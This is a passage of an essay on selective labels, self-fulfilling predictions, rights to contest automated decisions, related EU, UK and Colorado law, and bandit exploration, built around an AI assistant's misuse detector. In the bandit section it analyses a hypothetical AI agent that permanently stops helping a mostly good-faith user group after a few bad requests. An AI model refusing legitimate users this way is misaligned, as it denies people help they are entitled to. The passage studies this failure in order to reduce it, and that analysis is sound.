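Later work extends this approach. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train models as well as to evaluate them, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes more rigorous ways to estimate a system's performance from selectively labelled data. But contraction needs some decision-makers to be more lenient than others, and an AI company that applies one detector and one cutoff to every account doesn't have that variation.

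### Retraining on the people a model accepts

An operator may not be able to correct these mistakes by retraining its model on fresh data. Research on performative prediction studies repeated retraining of models whose use changes the population they predict. A lender's rules, for example, may lead applicants to change how they handle money. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that if people react weakly enough to each new version, retraining settles on a stable model, one that is the best choice for the population its use creates.

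That result assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In the paper's example (Proposition 3.1), every applicant would repay a loan. Applicants differ in one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%.

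The model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to B. It gives each applicant the score θx and accepts anyone whose score is at least 0. It estimates the probability that an applicant will repay as σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)). Each time the lender retrains the model, it picks the θ with the lowest average loss. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened.

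If the lender could see all the outcomes, the average loss would be

J(θ) = 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1. Because σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ, the loss always rises with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. Every applicant then scores 0 and gets a loan.

If the lender starts with any θ above 0, however small, it rejects applicants with x = −1 because their scores are negative. It sees outcomes only for the 10% with x = 1, all of whom repay. The loss for this group alone is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 3, the model gives accepted applicants a 95% chance of repaying and everyone else a 5% chance. The next batch of data is the same, so θ stays at B. Every accepted applicant repays, so the model's record is perfect, even though the 90% who are rejected would also have repaid.

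No applicant changes their behaviour in this example, so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes. More data would not help, because it would contain more of the same 10%. The example is a worst case, though, because the model has only one parameter and cannot raise its estimate for one group without lowering it for the other. A more flexible model might have predicted from the 10% that everyone repays, but it would have had no outcomes from the other 90% to support that prediction.

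### Assuming the worst about missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a repair that uses real outcomes for accepted people and a cautious calculation for everyone else. The lender supplies a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each rejected person's probability of repaying. The method then chooses the model with the highest worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy if the true probabilities are the least favourable to it within those limits. Because the worst case is defined by the model's accuracy, the method doesn't simply assume that rejected people would default.

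For a rejected person, the method replaces the unknown loss with

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the person defaults and Δ is the additional loss if they repay. This expression is always at least as large as the true expected loss, provided the limits are correct.

In the example, whether the repair gets the rejected 90% a loan depends on the limits. A lender that knows nothing about them must use l = 0 and u = 1. The repair then gives θ ≈ 0.11 instead of B, and the model puts their chance of repaying at 47%. That is much less wrong than 5%, but their score is still negative, so they don't get a loan. If the lender knows that at least one in nine of them would repay, the repair gives θ = 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

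To find useful limits, the lender needs to know how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar people. Valdrighi and colleagues call this rate L_x. If accepted applicants repay with probability α, someone at distance d from them repays with a probability of at least α − L_x × d. In the example, accepted applicants always repay and the two groups are 2 units apart. If L_x is 0.15, at least 70% of the rejected group would repay, and the repair accepts them. If L_x is 0.5 or more, the lower limit falls to zero and they stay rejected.

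A lender with a strict cutoff cannot work out L_x from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues assume L_x is known in their main experiments, and in a further test they estimate it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. Their repair may therefore reduce how much exploration a lender needs, but the lender still needs some.

The researchers tested the repair in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. With L_x known, the repaired model finished at a distance of 0.212 from the stable model that a lender who saw every applicant's outcome would reach. Retraining only on accepted applicants left a larger gap, and reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. Overstating L_x by half raised the distance to 0.282. Understating it by half lowered the distance to 0.159, but then the limits may be wrong and the guarantee may fail. Most rejected applicants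 in this simulation were in fact unlikely to repay, so it is a much milder test than the example in which everyone would repay.

### People learn from one-sided evidence too

Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem, because people form impressions from the same kind of one-sided evidence. Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) models this mathematically. People go back to those they like and avoid those they dislike, so a mistaken bad impression lasts, while later meetings can correct a mistaken good one.

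Suppose everyone is pleasant at half of their meetings, and people rate each other by the share of pleasant meetings so far. Half of all first meetings go badly, and those pairs never meet again, so their ratings stay at 0. The other half meet once more, and their ratings end up at 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average rating is therefore 0.375, below the true figure of 0.5, even if nobody reasons badly or remembers selectively.

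Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested a similar idea in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money in an economic game. They underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Some participants then learned how every stranger had behaved, and others learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. Full feedback made people less cynical, but feedback limited to those they had trusted did not have the same effect.

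Staff who review suspended accounts are in a similar position to the second group. They may find out if someone they reinstate later runs a scam, but they won't find out which of the people they kept out would have done nothing wrong.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the bail example, jailing someone hides whether they would have returned to court, but it doesn't change the answer. A self-fulfilling prediction, by contrast, leads to an action that helps cause the predicted outcome. The recorded outcome then seems to confirm the prediction. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that researchers who study fairness in algorithms have paid little attention to this.

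Both problems can affect the same patient. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody can know whether they would have recovered. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them (57%), a decision to limit treatment or a fatal complication hid whether they would have recovered. If researchers record all these deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on the data largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment.

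Shen and colleagues instead used assessments from earlier clinical research, in which three to five experts had estimated each of these patients' chances if treatment had continued. Models that performed similarly on patients with known outcomes gave quite different estimates for the others. Bringing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts may be wrong too, so comparing their estimates with a model's can show where the two differ but not which is right.

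### How a harmful model can keep its accuracy

An accurate model can still be harmful to use, even when every outcome is visible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple kind of medical model. In its hypothetical example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

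The table illustrates this case with invented numbers for 100 patients in each group. It reports accuracy as the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
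| Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's measured accuracy improves. The proof relies on the same mechanism. It assumes that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups, withdrawing it from the group with the worse prognosis widens the gap between their outcomes. This makes the groups easier to tell apart, so the AUC stays the same or rises. This is true no matter how accurate the model was before the hospital began using it.

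The AUC measures only whether a model ranks people correctly. Calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal a change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model, it would learn to predict 20%, and its forecasts would then look accurate despite the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay calibrated before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatment, or changes treatment only for patients whose outcomes the treatment doesn't affect. A useful model may therefore lose calibration because it helps people.

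They recommend a randomized trial that gives the model to some caregivers but not others and compares how their patients fare. Their result shows that this kind of harm is possible, even with ordinary treatment effects, but not how often it happens. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the proof does not cover models with many patient features or hospitals that already treated some groups differently.

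### Is the prediction itself to blame?

Zezulka and Genin argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. In their view, a prediction used to allocate help affects people only by changing who receives it. When a hospital withholds treatment because of a prediction, for example, it is the lack of treatment that shortens the patient's life. They think the problem arises because ordinary forecasts mix together what happens with help and what happens without it.

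They write the outcome as

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

where D is 1 if the person gets help and 0 otherwise, Y¹ is the outcome with help, and Y⁰ is the outcome without it. An ordinary model predicts Y, which depends partly on whom institutions helped in the past. When such a model labels someone high risk, the label could mean that they will do badly whatever anyone does, or that they will do badly unless someone steps in. The first reading is a reason to give up on the person, and the second is a reason to help.

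One example is job training for people who have recently lost work. In Swiss data, the workers at highest risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places on the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most. If caseworkers took a high risk score to mean that training would be wasted, these workers would miss out again, stay unemployed and seem to prove the score right.

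Mistaken predictions of low risk are easier to notice than mistaken predictions of high risk. Zezulka and Genin describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors relied on the model and sent such patients home, more of them would die, and the doctors would realise something was wrong. But if someone wrongly rated as high risk goes without help and then does badly, the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake.

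Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend predicting outcomes both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of surviving six months with treatment and 20% without, while the other patients have a 60% chance either way. A doctor who saw those figures would not withhold treatment from the first group to give it to the second.

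This is a good answer when an institution has data on similar people with and without help. It also assumes that the prediction affects people only through the decision, which would be false if, say, a low score made a nurse less attentive. For a misuse detector, though, selective labels are a problem again. A suspended user cannot misuse the service, so the operator needs to predict what the user would do with full access. If it suspends every account of a certain kind, it has no data on how those users would behave with full access.

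## Is a person owed an exit when the prediction is usually right?

Most of the imaginary assistant's flags are wrong, so it is easy to argue that flagged users should have an exit. The argument is harder to make if the detector is nearly perfect. Suppose a new version flags 1,000 accounts, and 999 of their owners would misuse the service. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several reasons why the remaining person should still have an exit, and some of these remain more convincing than others as accuracy rises.

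### Predictions fail

The simplest reason to give people an exit is that predictions are sometimes wrong, but this reason weakens as predictions improve. The reviewers in the earlier example clear 90% of innocent users and 10% of misusers. With the original detector, they would reinstate 1,782 innocent people and 90 misusers. With the nearly perfect detector, they would reinstate about 100 misusers and have a 90% chance of reinstating the one innocent person. Review would then do more good than harm only if wrongly suspending someone is at least 111 times as bad as letting a misuser back in.

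Stricter reviewers could change this. If they cleared only one misuser in 1,000, they would reinstate about one misuser for each innocent user. High accuracy is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence in appeals, and a reason to abolish them only if innocent users cannot get that evidence.

The operator also has to know that its detector is this good, and its own records can't show that if it suspends everyone it flags. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe doctors who withdraw life support whenever a test predicts that a coma patient will do badly. Those patients then have no chance to prove the test wrong by recovering, so doctors who grow more confident in it are mistaking a lack of feedback for a good record. An operator that closed its appeals because of its detector's record would make the same mistake and lose one of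 the few ways to discover it. Accuracy weakens the case for an exit only if someone has measured it independently, for example by letting some flagged users carry on.

### A person can be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that a decision-maker should not assume that a rule fits a particular person. A rule's accuracy is an average, so a rule that works well for most people can still fail someone through no fault of their own. They say that before harming someone, a decision-maker should take enough care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care for greater harms.

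"The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule" uses three factors to judge whether a decision-maker has properly considered that a person may be an exception: how much the rule takes into account about the person, how uncertain the prediction remains, and how much harm the decision could do. More information doesn't always reduce uncertainty. A medical model that compares patients by their height and weight in every year of their lives, not just today, will have fewer similar past patients to base its prediction on. Some uncertainty also remains however much anyone knows, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

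A careful decision can respect this right even if it turns out to be mistaken. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, the method would wrong even those who got the sentence they deserved. Someone who has lost the chance to disprove a prediction can therefore still challenge the grounds for it. A jailed defendant cannot prove that they would have come back to court, but they can argue that the judge had too little reason to think they wouldn't.

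US courts already accept something similar for the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because sentencing must consider the individual's character, record and circumstances. Courts have been less demanding about algorithms. Eric Loomis received six years in prison in Wisconsin after the sentencing court consulted a risk tool whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. It accepted the tool's use of gender because this improved accuracy, and noted that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that an average could not show whether the tool suited Loomis, and that the ruling left him with an enormous burden of proof.

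Cen and Raghavan weigh certainty against harm, so a nearly perfect detector would probably meet their standard for refusing a request or pausing an account, but it might not meet the standard for prison. They imagine an official who must decide, from facts available at birth, whether to confine a baby for life as a future murderer. Most people would refuse to confine the baby, however detailed the facts. But they would refuse partly because nobody believes such a prediction could be reliable, so the example doesn't settle what to do if one were. Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to others and give no figure for how much certainty is enough.

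Their argument is stronger when many institutions use the same model. Employers who judge applicants independently make different mistakes, so an applicant one employer overlooks may impress another. If they all use one algorithm, they all reject the same person. An error rate of one in 1,000 could then leave one person in 1,000 unable to find any job, which is much worse than everyone facing a small risk of being wrongly rejected at each application.

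### People can choose otherwise

Cen and Raghavan also object that judging people by a prediction holds them responsible for what others did. If a college treats its forecast of an applicant's grades as certain, it holds the applicant responsible for how earlier students who looked similar performed. The applicant could still work harder, find a tutor or make different friends.

People can be free to choose and still be predictable, though. A detector may be nearly perfect because it predicts free choices well, just as people can often tell what an old friend will order for dinner. But freedom does rule out blame, since none of the 1,000 flagged users has done anything yet. The operator can defend a restriction as prevention but not as punishment, so it should restrict people no more than prevention requires and leave them room to change their minds.

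Another argument is that trusting people can change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes an example from McGeer's *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), in which parents let their teenagers use the family car. The parents think the teenagers may well abuse this trust, but hope it will make them more responsible over time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the idea goes back at least to Horsburgh's *The ethics of trust* (1960). If it works, a forecast based on how people behaved when nobody trusted them may be wrong about how they would behave if someone did.

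A school experiment that King and Mertens describe gives the idea some support. Researchers picked about 20% of the pupils at random and told their teachers that a test had shown these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen more than those of the other pupils. Psychologists dispute how large such effects are, and raising a teacher's hopes for a child is different from restoring a suspected scammer's account.

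Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, argues that trust should normally follow the evidence, and that it is unstable when betrayal is tempting and has few consequences. The teenager has to face their parents the next morning, but someone with a throwaway email address has no one to face. If the operator restores an account without telling its owner, the owner may not feel trusted. And if the nearly perfect detector predicts what people would do with full access, its forecast already includes any good effect that being trusted would have on them. The argument from trust is therefore strongest for a person who has a continuing relationship with the decision-maker, and weakest for an anonymous stranger.

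You can trust someone and still guard against the risk. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, considers a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. The parent still trusts the teenager, because the insurance only limits the damage if something goes wrong. The parent would not be trusting the teenager if they sent a team along to watch the teenager drive. An operator could similarly restore a flagged account but temporarily cap the number of strangers it can message in a day.

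### An accurate prediction can cause its own success

A prediction's accuracy doesn't justify denying a person an exit if acting on the prediction helped make it true. King and Mertens illustrate this with police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem right. Another rotates officers through the hotspots without adding any, and a third keeps officers away to spare them stress. Both see the forecasts fail. Because the first captain's decisions distorted the crime figures, only that captain has no reason to look for the bug.

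The people who built a model and the people who used it may both feel that they aren't responsible for the result. The builders can say they only made a forecast, and the users can say they only relied on it. King and Mertens think it may not be entirely reasonable to ask either group to justify the outcome, because neither thought they could influence it. But they still count the prediction as a cause, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. They compare it to a careless bonfire, which is the cause of a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. People who know that acting on a forecast will help to bring about a harm should have to justify the action with more than the forecast, however accurate it is.

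An action that makes a prediction come true needs a justification, and sometimes there is a good one. In the coma case, the doctors know that withdrawing life support will make the poor prognosis come true, but they may reasonably judge that withdrawing it is in the patient's interests.

The argument fits misuse detection less well, because suspending a user prevents the predicted misuse. But a prediction can also come true because it changes how people measure the outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the exam generously. Similarly, a reviewer who knows an account has a high risk score may read a novelist's question about poisons as a violation, and the operator will then count the prediction as correct. A reviewer who hasn't seen the score would be a better check.

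### Correct decisions still need reasons

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a reason to offer exits even when predictions are correct. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief among people subject to an authority that it uses its power rightfully. People ask who made the rules, why a decision went against them and whether they can challenge it. If they can't find out, even a correct decision looks arbitrary to them. Abiri cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they understand the explanation. For operators that can't explain every output, he suggests publishing stable rules, writing short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and offering a predictable second look.

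This reason would hold even if the predictor were perfect, but it concerns what people accept, which may differ from what they deserve. A company could win acceptance with a polite procedure that never reversed a decision. Similarly, Abiri argues that appeals and quasi-judicial boards can make a social media platform's decisions less arbitrary but don't justify giving a private company so much power over public speech.

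### The case against an exit

The people who would suffer from a mistaken release usually have no say in the appeal. If the operator restores a scammer's account, the victims never agreed to the risk and have no procedure of their own. With the nearly perfect detector, ordinary reviewers would release about 100 misusers to give one innocent person a 90% chance of release. That is unfair to the victims, and it would be indefensible if the detector looked for people planning murders.

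Dishonest people can use an exit too, by inventing a research project or borrowing someone's credentials. They may also be more persistent than an innocent user who gives up after one rejection. If each appeal independently has a 10% chance of success, a dishonest person who appeals ten times has a 65% chance of getting back in. Giving detailed reasons for a rejection would also help them avoid detection next time.

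Some of the harms are permanent. An operator that wrongly suspends an account can restore it next week, but nobody can bring back a murder victim. If the operator is unsure, keeping the person out for now looks much less harmful than letting them in.

These are strong reasons not to release people on weak evidence, and not to lift a restriction while a review is under way. They are weaker reasons for refusing a review altogether. An operator can limit repeat appeals by requiring new evidence, and can explain a decision without publishing its detection methods. Cen and Raghavan also allow for harm to others in the procedure they propose:

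1. The person shows that the decision took too little account of individual facts, uncertainty or harm.
2. The decision-maker can answer that a different decision would have cost too much or done disproportionate harm to other people.
3. The person can still win by proposing an alternative that avoids those costs.

There is also reason to be cautious about taking an action that can't be undone, such as holding someone in a cell overnight or telling a parent that their child may be suicidal.

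### Before the action or after it

An exit can come before the action takes effect, such as a warning or a question the person can answer, or afterwards, such as an appeal. The moral arguments support somewhat different versions of each.

| Reason for an exit | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions fail | Needed if the action can't be undone | Yes, with a standard of evidence that rises with accuracy |
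| The person may be an exception | Yes; the decision-maker must rule this out first | Yes; the person can challenge the grounds without proving what they would have done |
| People can choose otherwise | Yes, a warning and time to change course | Yes, a chance to regain trust |
| The action may cause the outcome | Yes, a check on whether it would | Yes, using evidence that the action hasn't distorted |
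| Power needs to be legitimate | Rules that people can read in advance | Reasons and a second look |

The case against giving people an exit is strongest before the operator acts, because a warning gives a real attacker time to hide evidence or move faster. If the danger is serious and the operator can reverse the restriction, it should act first and review the case soon afterwards. If it can't reverse the action and the danger isn't immediate, it should ask the person first. The hardest case is a police report about an imminent attack, because there is no time to ask, and the harm may be permanent whether the operator reports an innocent person or fails to report a real attacker. Careful human review then has to replace the warning, and the person needs a way to correct the record later.

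### What the law requires in late 2026

Legislators have mostly created rights that people can use after a decision, and many of these rights cover only serious decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

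Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a scoring company to argue that it only predicts, the defence King and Mertens expect from model builders. By the same reasoning, a vendor of misuse scores might be responsible for bans its customers impose almost automatically.

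In 2025 the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month. The person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

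Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to human review or a reversal. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or policing, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not change Article 86's date, but the right has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

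The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users rights even when a decision has no legal or similarly significant effect. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store what users provide, to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts because a user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. Article 20 gives users the free complaints procedure described earlier, and platforms can't decide these complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Article 18 requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen, but gives the suspected user no appeal against the report.

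The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. Companies now have more legal grounds for making significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

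Colorado's AI law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state repealed and replaced its earlier AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The earlier act never took effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new one as narrower. 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out its main terms. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. After an unfavourable decision, an organisation has 30 days to explain it and tell the person how to request meaningful human review. People can also correct inaccurate data. Unlike the GDPR, the law can apply when a human makes the final decision, if the system's output materially influenced it.

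Individuals cannot sue under the Colorado law. The state attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 organisations have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year to comply and said the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" was too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

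The table applies each law to an assistant that refuses a request or closes an account.

| Law | One refused request | Loss of an account |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Rarely covered, because the effect is seldom serious enough | Possibly, if no human was involved and the person depended on the account |
| EU AI Act Article 86 | Not covered, unless the assistant is part of a listed high-risk decision with legal or similar effects | Same limit |
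| DSA Article 17 | Probably not, since the service hasn't restricted anything the user posted | Covered if the service counts as hosting and the ban concerns the user's content |
| DSA Articles 20 and 21 | Probably not | Covered on online platforms; doubtful for an assistant used only in private chats |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Rarely covered, because the effect is seldom serious enough | Possibly, if there was no meaningful human involvement and the effect was serious |
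| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not covered, unless it affects a listed decision such as a job or a loan | Same limit |

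## How can a system learn about people it would turn away, and at whose cost?

A right to contest a decision only helps people who use it. Exploration, in which an operator accepts some people it would normally reject, can also help people who never appeal, but some of those accepted will do what the model predicted. The resulting harm depends on how the operator chooses whom to accept, and it often falls on someone else.

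### Learning only from acceptances

Researchers study exploration through the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines and can learn what each one pays only by playing it. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best record, they may never find a better one, but if they keep trying the others, they will waste money on bad ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines a contextual bandit as a version in which the chooser also sees some information before each choice, such as a loan applicant's income.

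Accepting or rejecting people is a one-sided version of this problem, because the system sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Researchers call it apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), a learner looks at apples one at a time and decides from their appearance which ones to taste. Tasting a bad apple is unpleasant, but the learner has no other way to find out whether an apple is good. In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each case and sees the true answer only after predicting 1. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner records a star in place of the outcome after each prediction of 0. A lender's records would have a star for each applicant it rejected, in place of whether that person would have repaid.

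An early solution is to taste a random sample of the apples that look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) reuses this solution.

Misuse can be harder to recognise than a bad apple, because the operator of an assistant sees what a user asks for but often not what the user does with the answer. The calculations below assume that the operator can tell when a request it accepted led to misuse.

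### How bad luck shuts out a good group

Suppose an AI agent keeps a record for each group of similar users, such as people with new accounts who ask about network security. One group sends 1,000 requests a month, and 95% of them are in good faith, but the agent doesn't know this. After ten interactions it checks the record and stops helping the group if fewer than 90% were in good faith, so two bad requests are enough to make it stop.

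The chance of at most one bad request in ten is

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.914

The agent therefore shuts out such a group 8.6% of the time. It then gets no more data about the group, so the exclusion is permanent. If the agent also checks the record after every later interaction, the chance that it eventually shuts the group out rises to about 32%, because a bad run at any point is enough to exclude the group, even after a good one. Each exclusion leaves about 950 honest requests a month unanswered.

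Now suppose the agent accepts a random 2% of the requests it would otherwise refuse. That gives it 20 trials a month, of which on average 19 will be in good faith and one will be a misuse. With 19 good trials, the group's record goes from 8 good requests out of 10 to 27 out of 30, or 90%, and the group gets its access back. But there is a 26% chance that two or more of the 20 trials go wrong and the group has to wait longer.

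If half of the group's requests really are malicious, the same trials allow many more misuses, ten a month, and the group rightly stays shut out. After a year the agent would have allowed about 120 misuses, mostly to confirm what it had learned in the first month.

The agent could limit this harm by ending a trial at the third misuse, so that the bad group would cause three misuses instead of ten. But 7.5% of the good group's trials would also reach three misuses, and if the agent never tried again, it would repeat the original mistake.

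### Three ways to choose whom to try

The 2% rule is a form of epsilon-greedy, the simplest bandit algorithm. Epsilon is the share of decisions the algorithm sets aside for exploration.

1. Estimate the group's good-faith rate from its record.
2. Accept requests if the estimate is at least 90%.
3. If the estimate is lower, accept a random 2% anyway.
4. Add the outcomes of all accepted requests to the record.

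Epsilon-greedy gives a group that will almost certainly do badly as many exploratory trials as one whose prospects are uncertain, and it keeps doing so until someone lowers the exploration rate. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm instead rates each group as highly as its record plausibly allows.

1. Estimate the good-faith rate.
2. Calculate a margin of error, which shrinks as the record grows.
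3. Add the margin to the estimate.
4. Accept requests if the total is at least 90%.

With a margin of two standard errors, a record of 8 out of 10 gives 80% plus about 25 percentage points, so the agent keeps accepting requests. A record of 80 out of 100 gives 80% plus 8 points, so the agent stops accepting them. Many versions slowly widen the margin over time, which eventually gives a rejected group another chance.

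Thompson sampling explores in proportion to its doubt.

1. Work out how likely each possible good-faith rate is, given the record.
2. Draw one rate at random according to those probabilities.
3. Accept the request if the rate drawn is at least 90%.
4. Update the probabilities with the outcome.

If the agent starts by treating every rate as equally likely, a record of 8 out of 10 leaves a 9% chance that the true rate is 90% or more, so the agent will accept about 9% of requests at first. The table shows how many of the next 1,000 requests each algorithm would accept if the record stayed the same.

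| Good-faith record | Epsilon-greedy (2%) | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 20 | 1,000 | About 90 |
| 5 out of 10 | 20 | 0 | Fewer than 1 |
| 80 out of 100 | 20 | 0 | About 1 |

UCB and Thompson sampling both concentrate their trials where the record leaves real doubt. UCB gives more trials to a group with a short record than Thompson sampling does, so it leads to more harm if that group turns out to be malicious.

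An operator would do better to program one of these rules than to let a language model decide how to explore. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the names of the options biased how language models explored, so an agent might give a group fewer trials because of the group's name.

### What regret promises, and to whom

Researchers compare these algorithms by their regret, the total loss from a sequence of decisions compared with the best decisions in hindsight. In a hiring model by Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, each of N firms hires one worker, and regret is

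Reg(N) = Σ (skill of the best candidate − skill of the worker hired)

where "skill" means the best possible prediction from what a firm can see. If firms keep making the same mistake, regret grows in proportion to N. Good algorithms keep it to roughly √N. After 100 times as many decisions, total regret is then only ten times as large, so the average loss per decision has fallen by 90%.

This promise covers only the total, so an algorithm can keep it while an individual does badly. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants belong to a small group, and each wrongful rejection adds 1 to regret. Rejecting all 100 adds only 100, while √100,000 is about 316, so an algorithm could turn away the whole group and still have low regret. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) make the same criticism in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, that regret is too broad a measure to show what happens to a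 small group. Regret also doesn't reflect when the mistakes happen. Someone whom the algorithm rejects on its first day doesn't benefit from its accuracy a year later unless they come back.

The guarantee also depends on unbiased feedback. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a hiring committee that favours people like its own members. Everyone it hires joins the committee, so each hire from a group makes that group look better without changing its true quality. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can then get stuck on the worse group, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Hiring from each group in turn, and dropping a group only when the evidence against it is clear, is much simpler and nearly optimal. Staff who judge an AI system's trial accounts could cause a similar problem if they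 are more suspicious of requests from unfamiliar kinds of users.

### Why employers and lenders stop learning

Komiyama and Noda show that a market can fail to learn about a group even if no employer is prejudiced. In their model, firms share data about past hires and always choose the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The two groups of workers are equally skilled, but firms don't know this, so they estimate separately for each group how a worker's characteristics relate to skill. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms underestimate the group. They then hire from the majority and collect no data that would correct the estimate.

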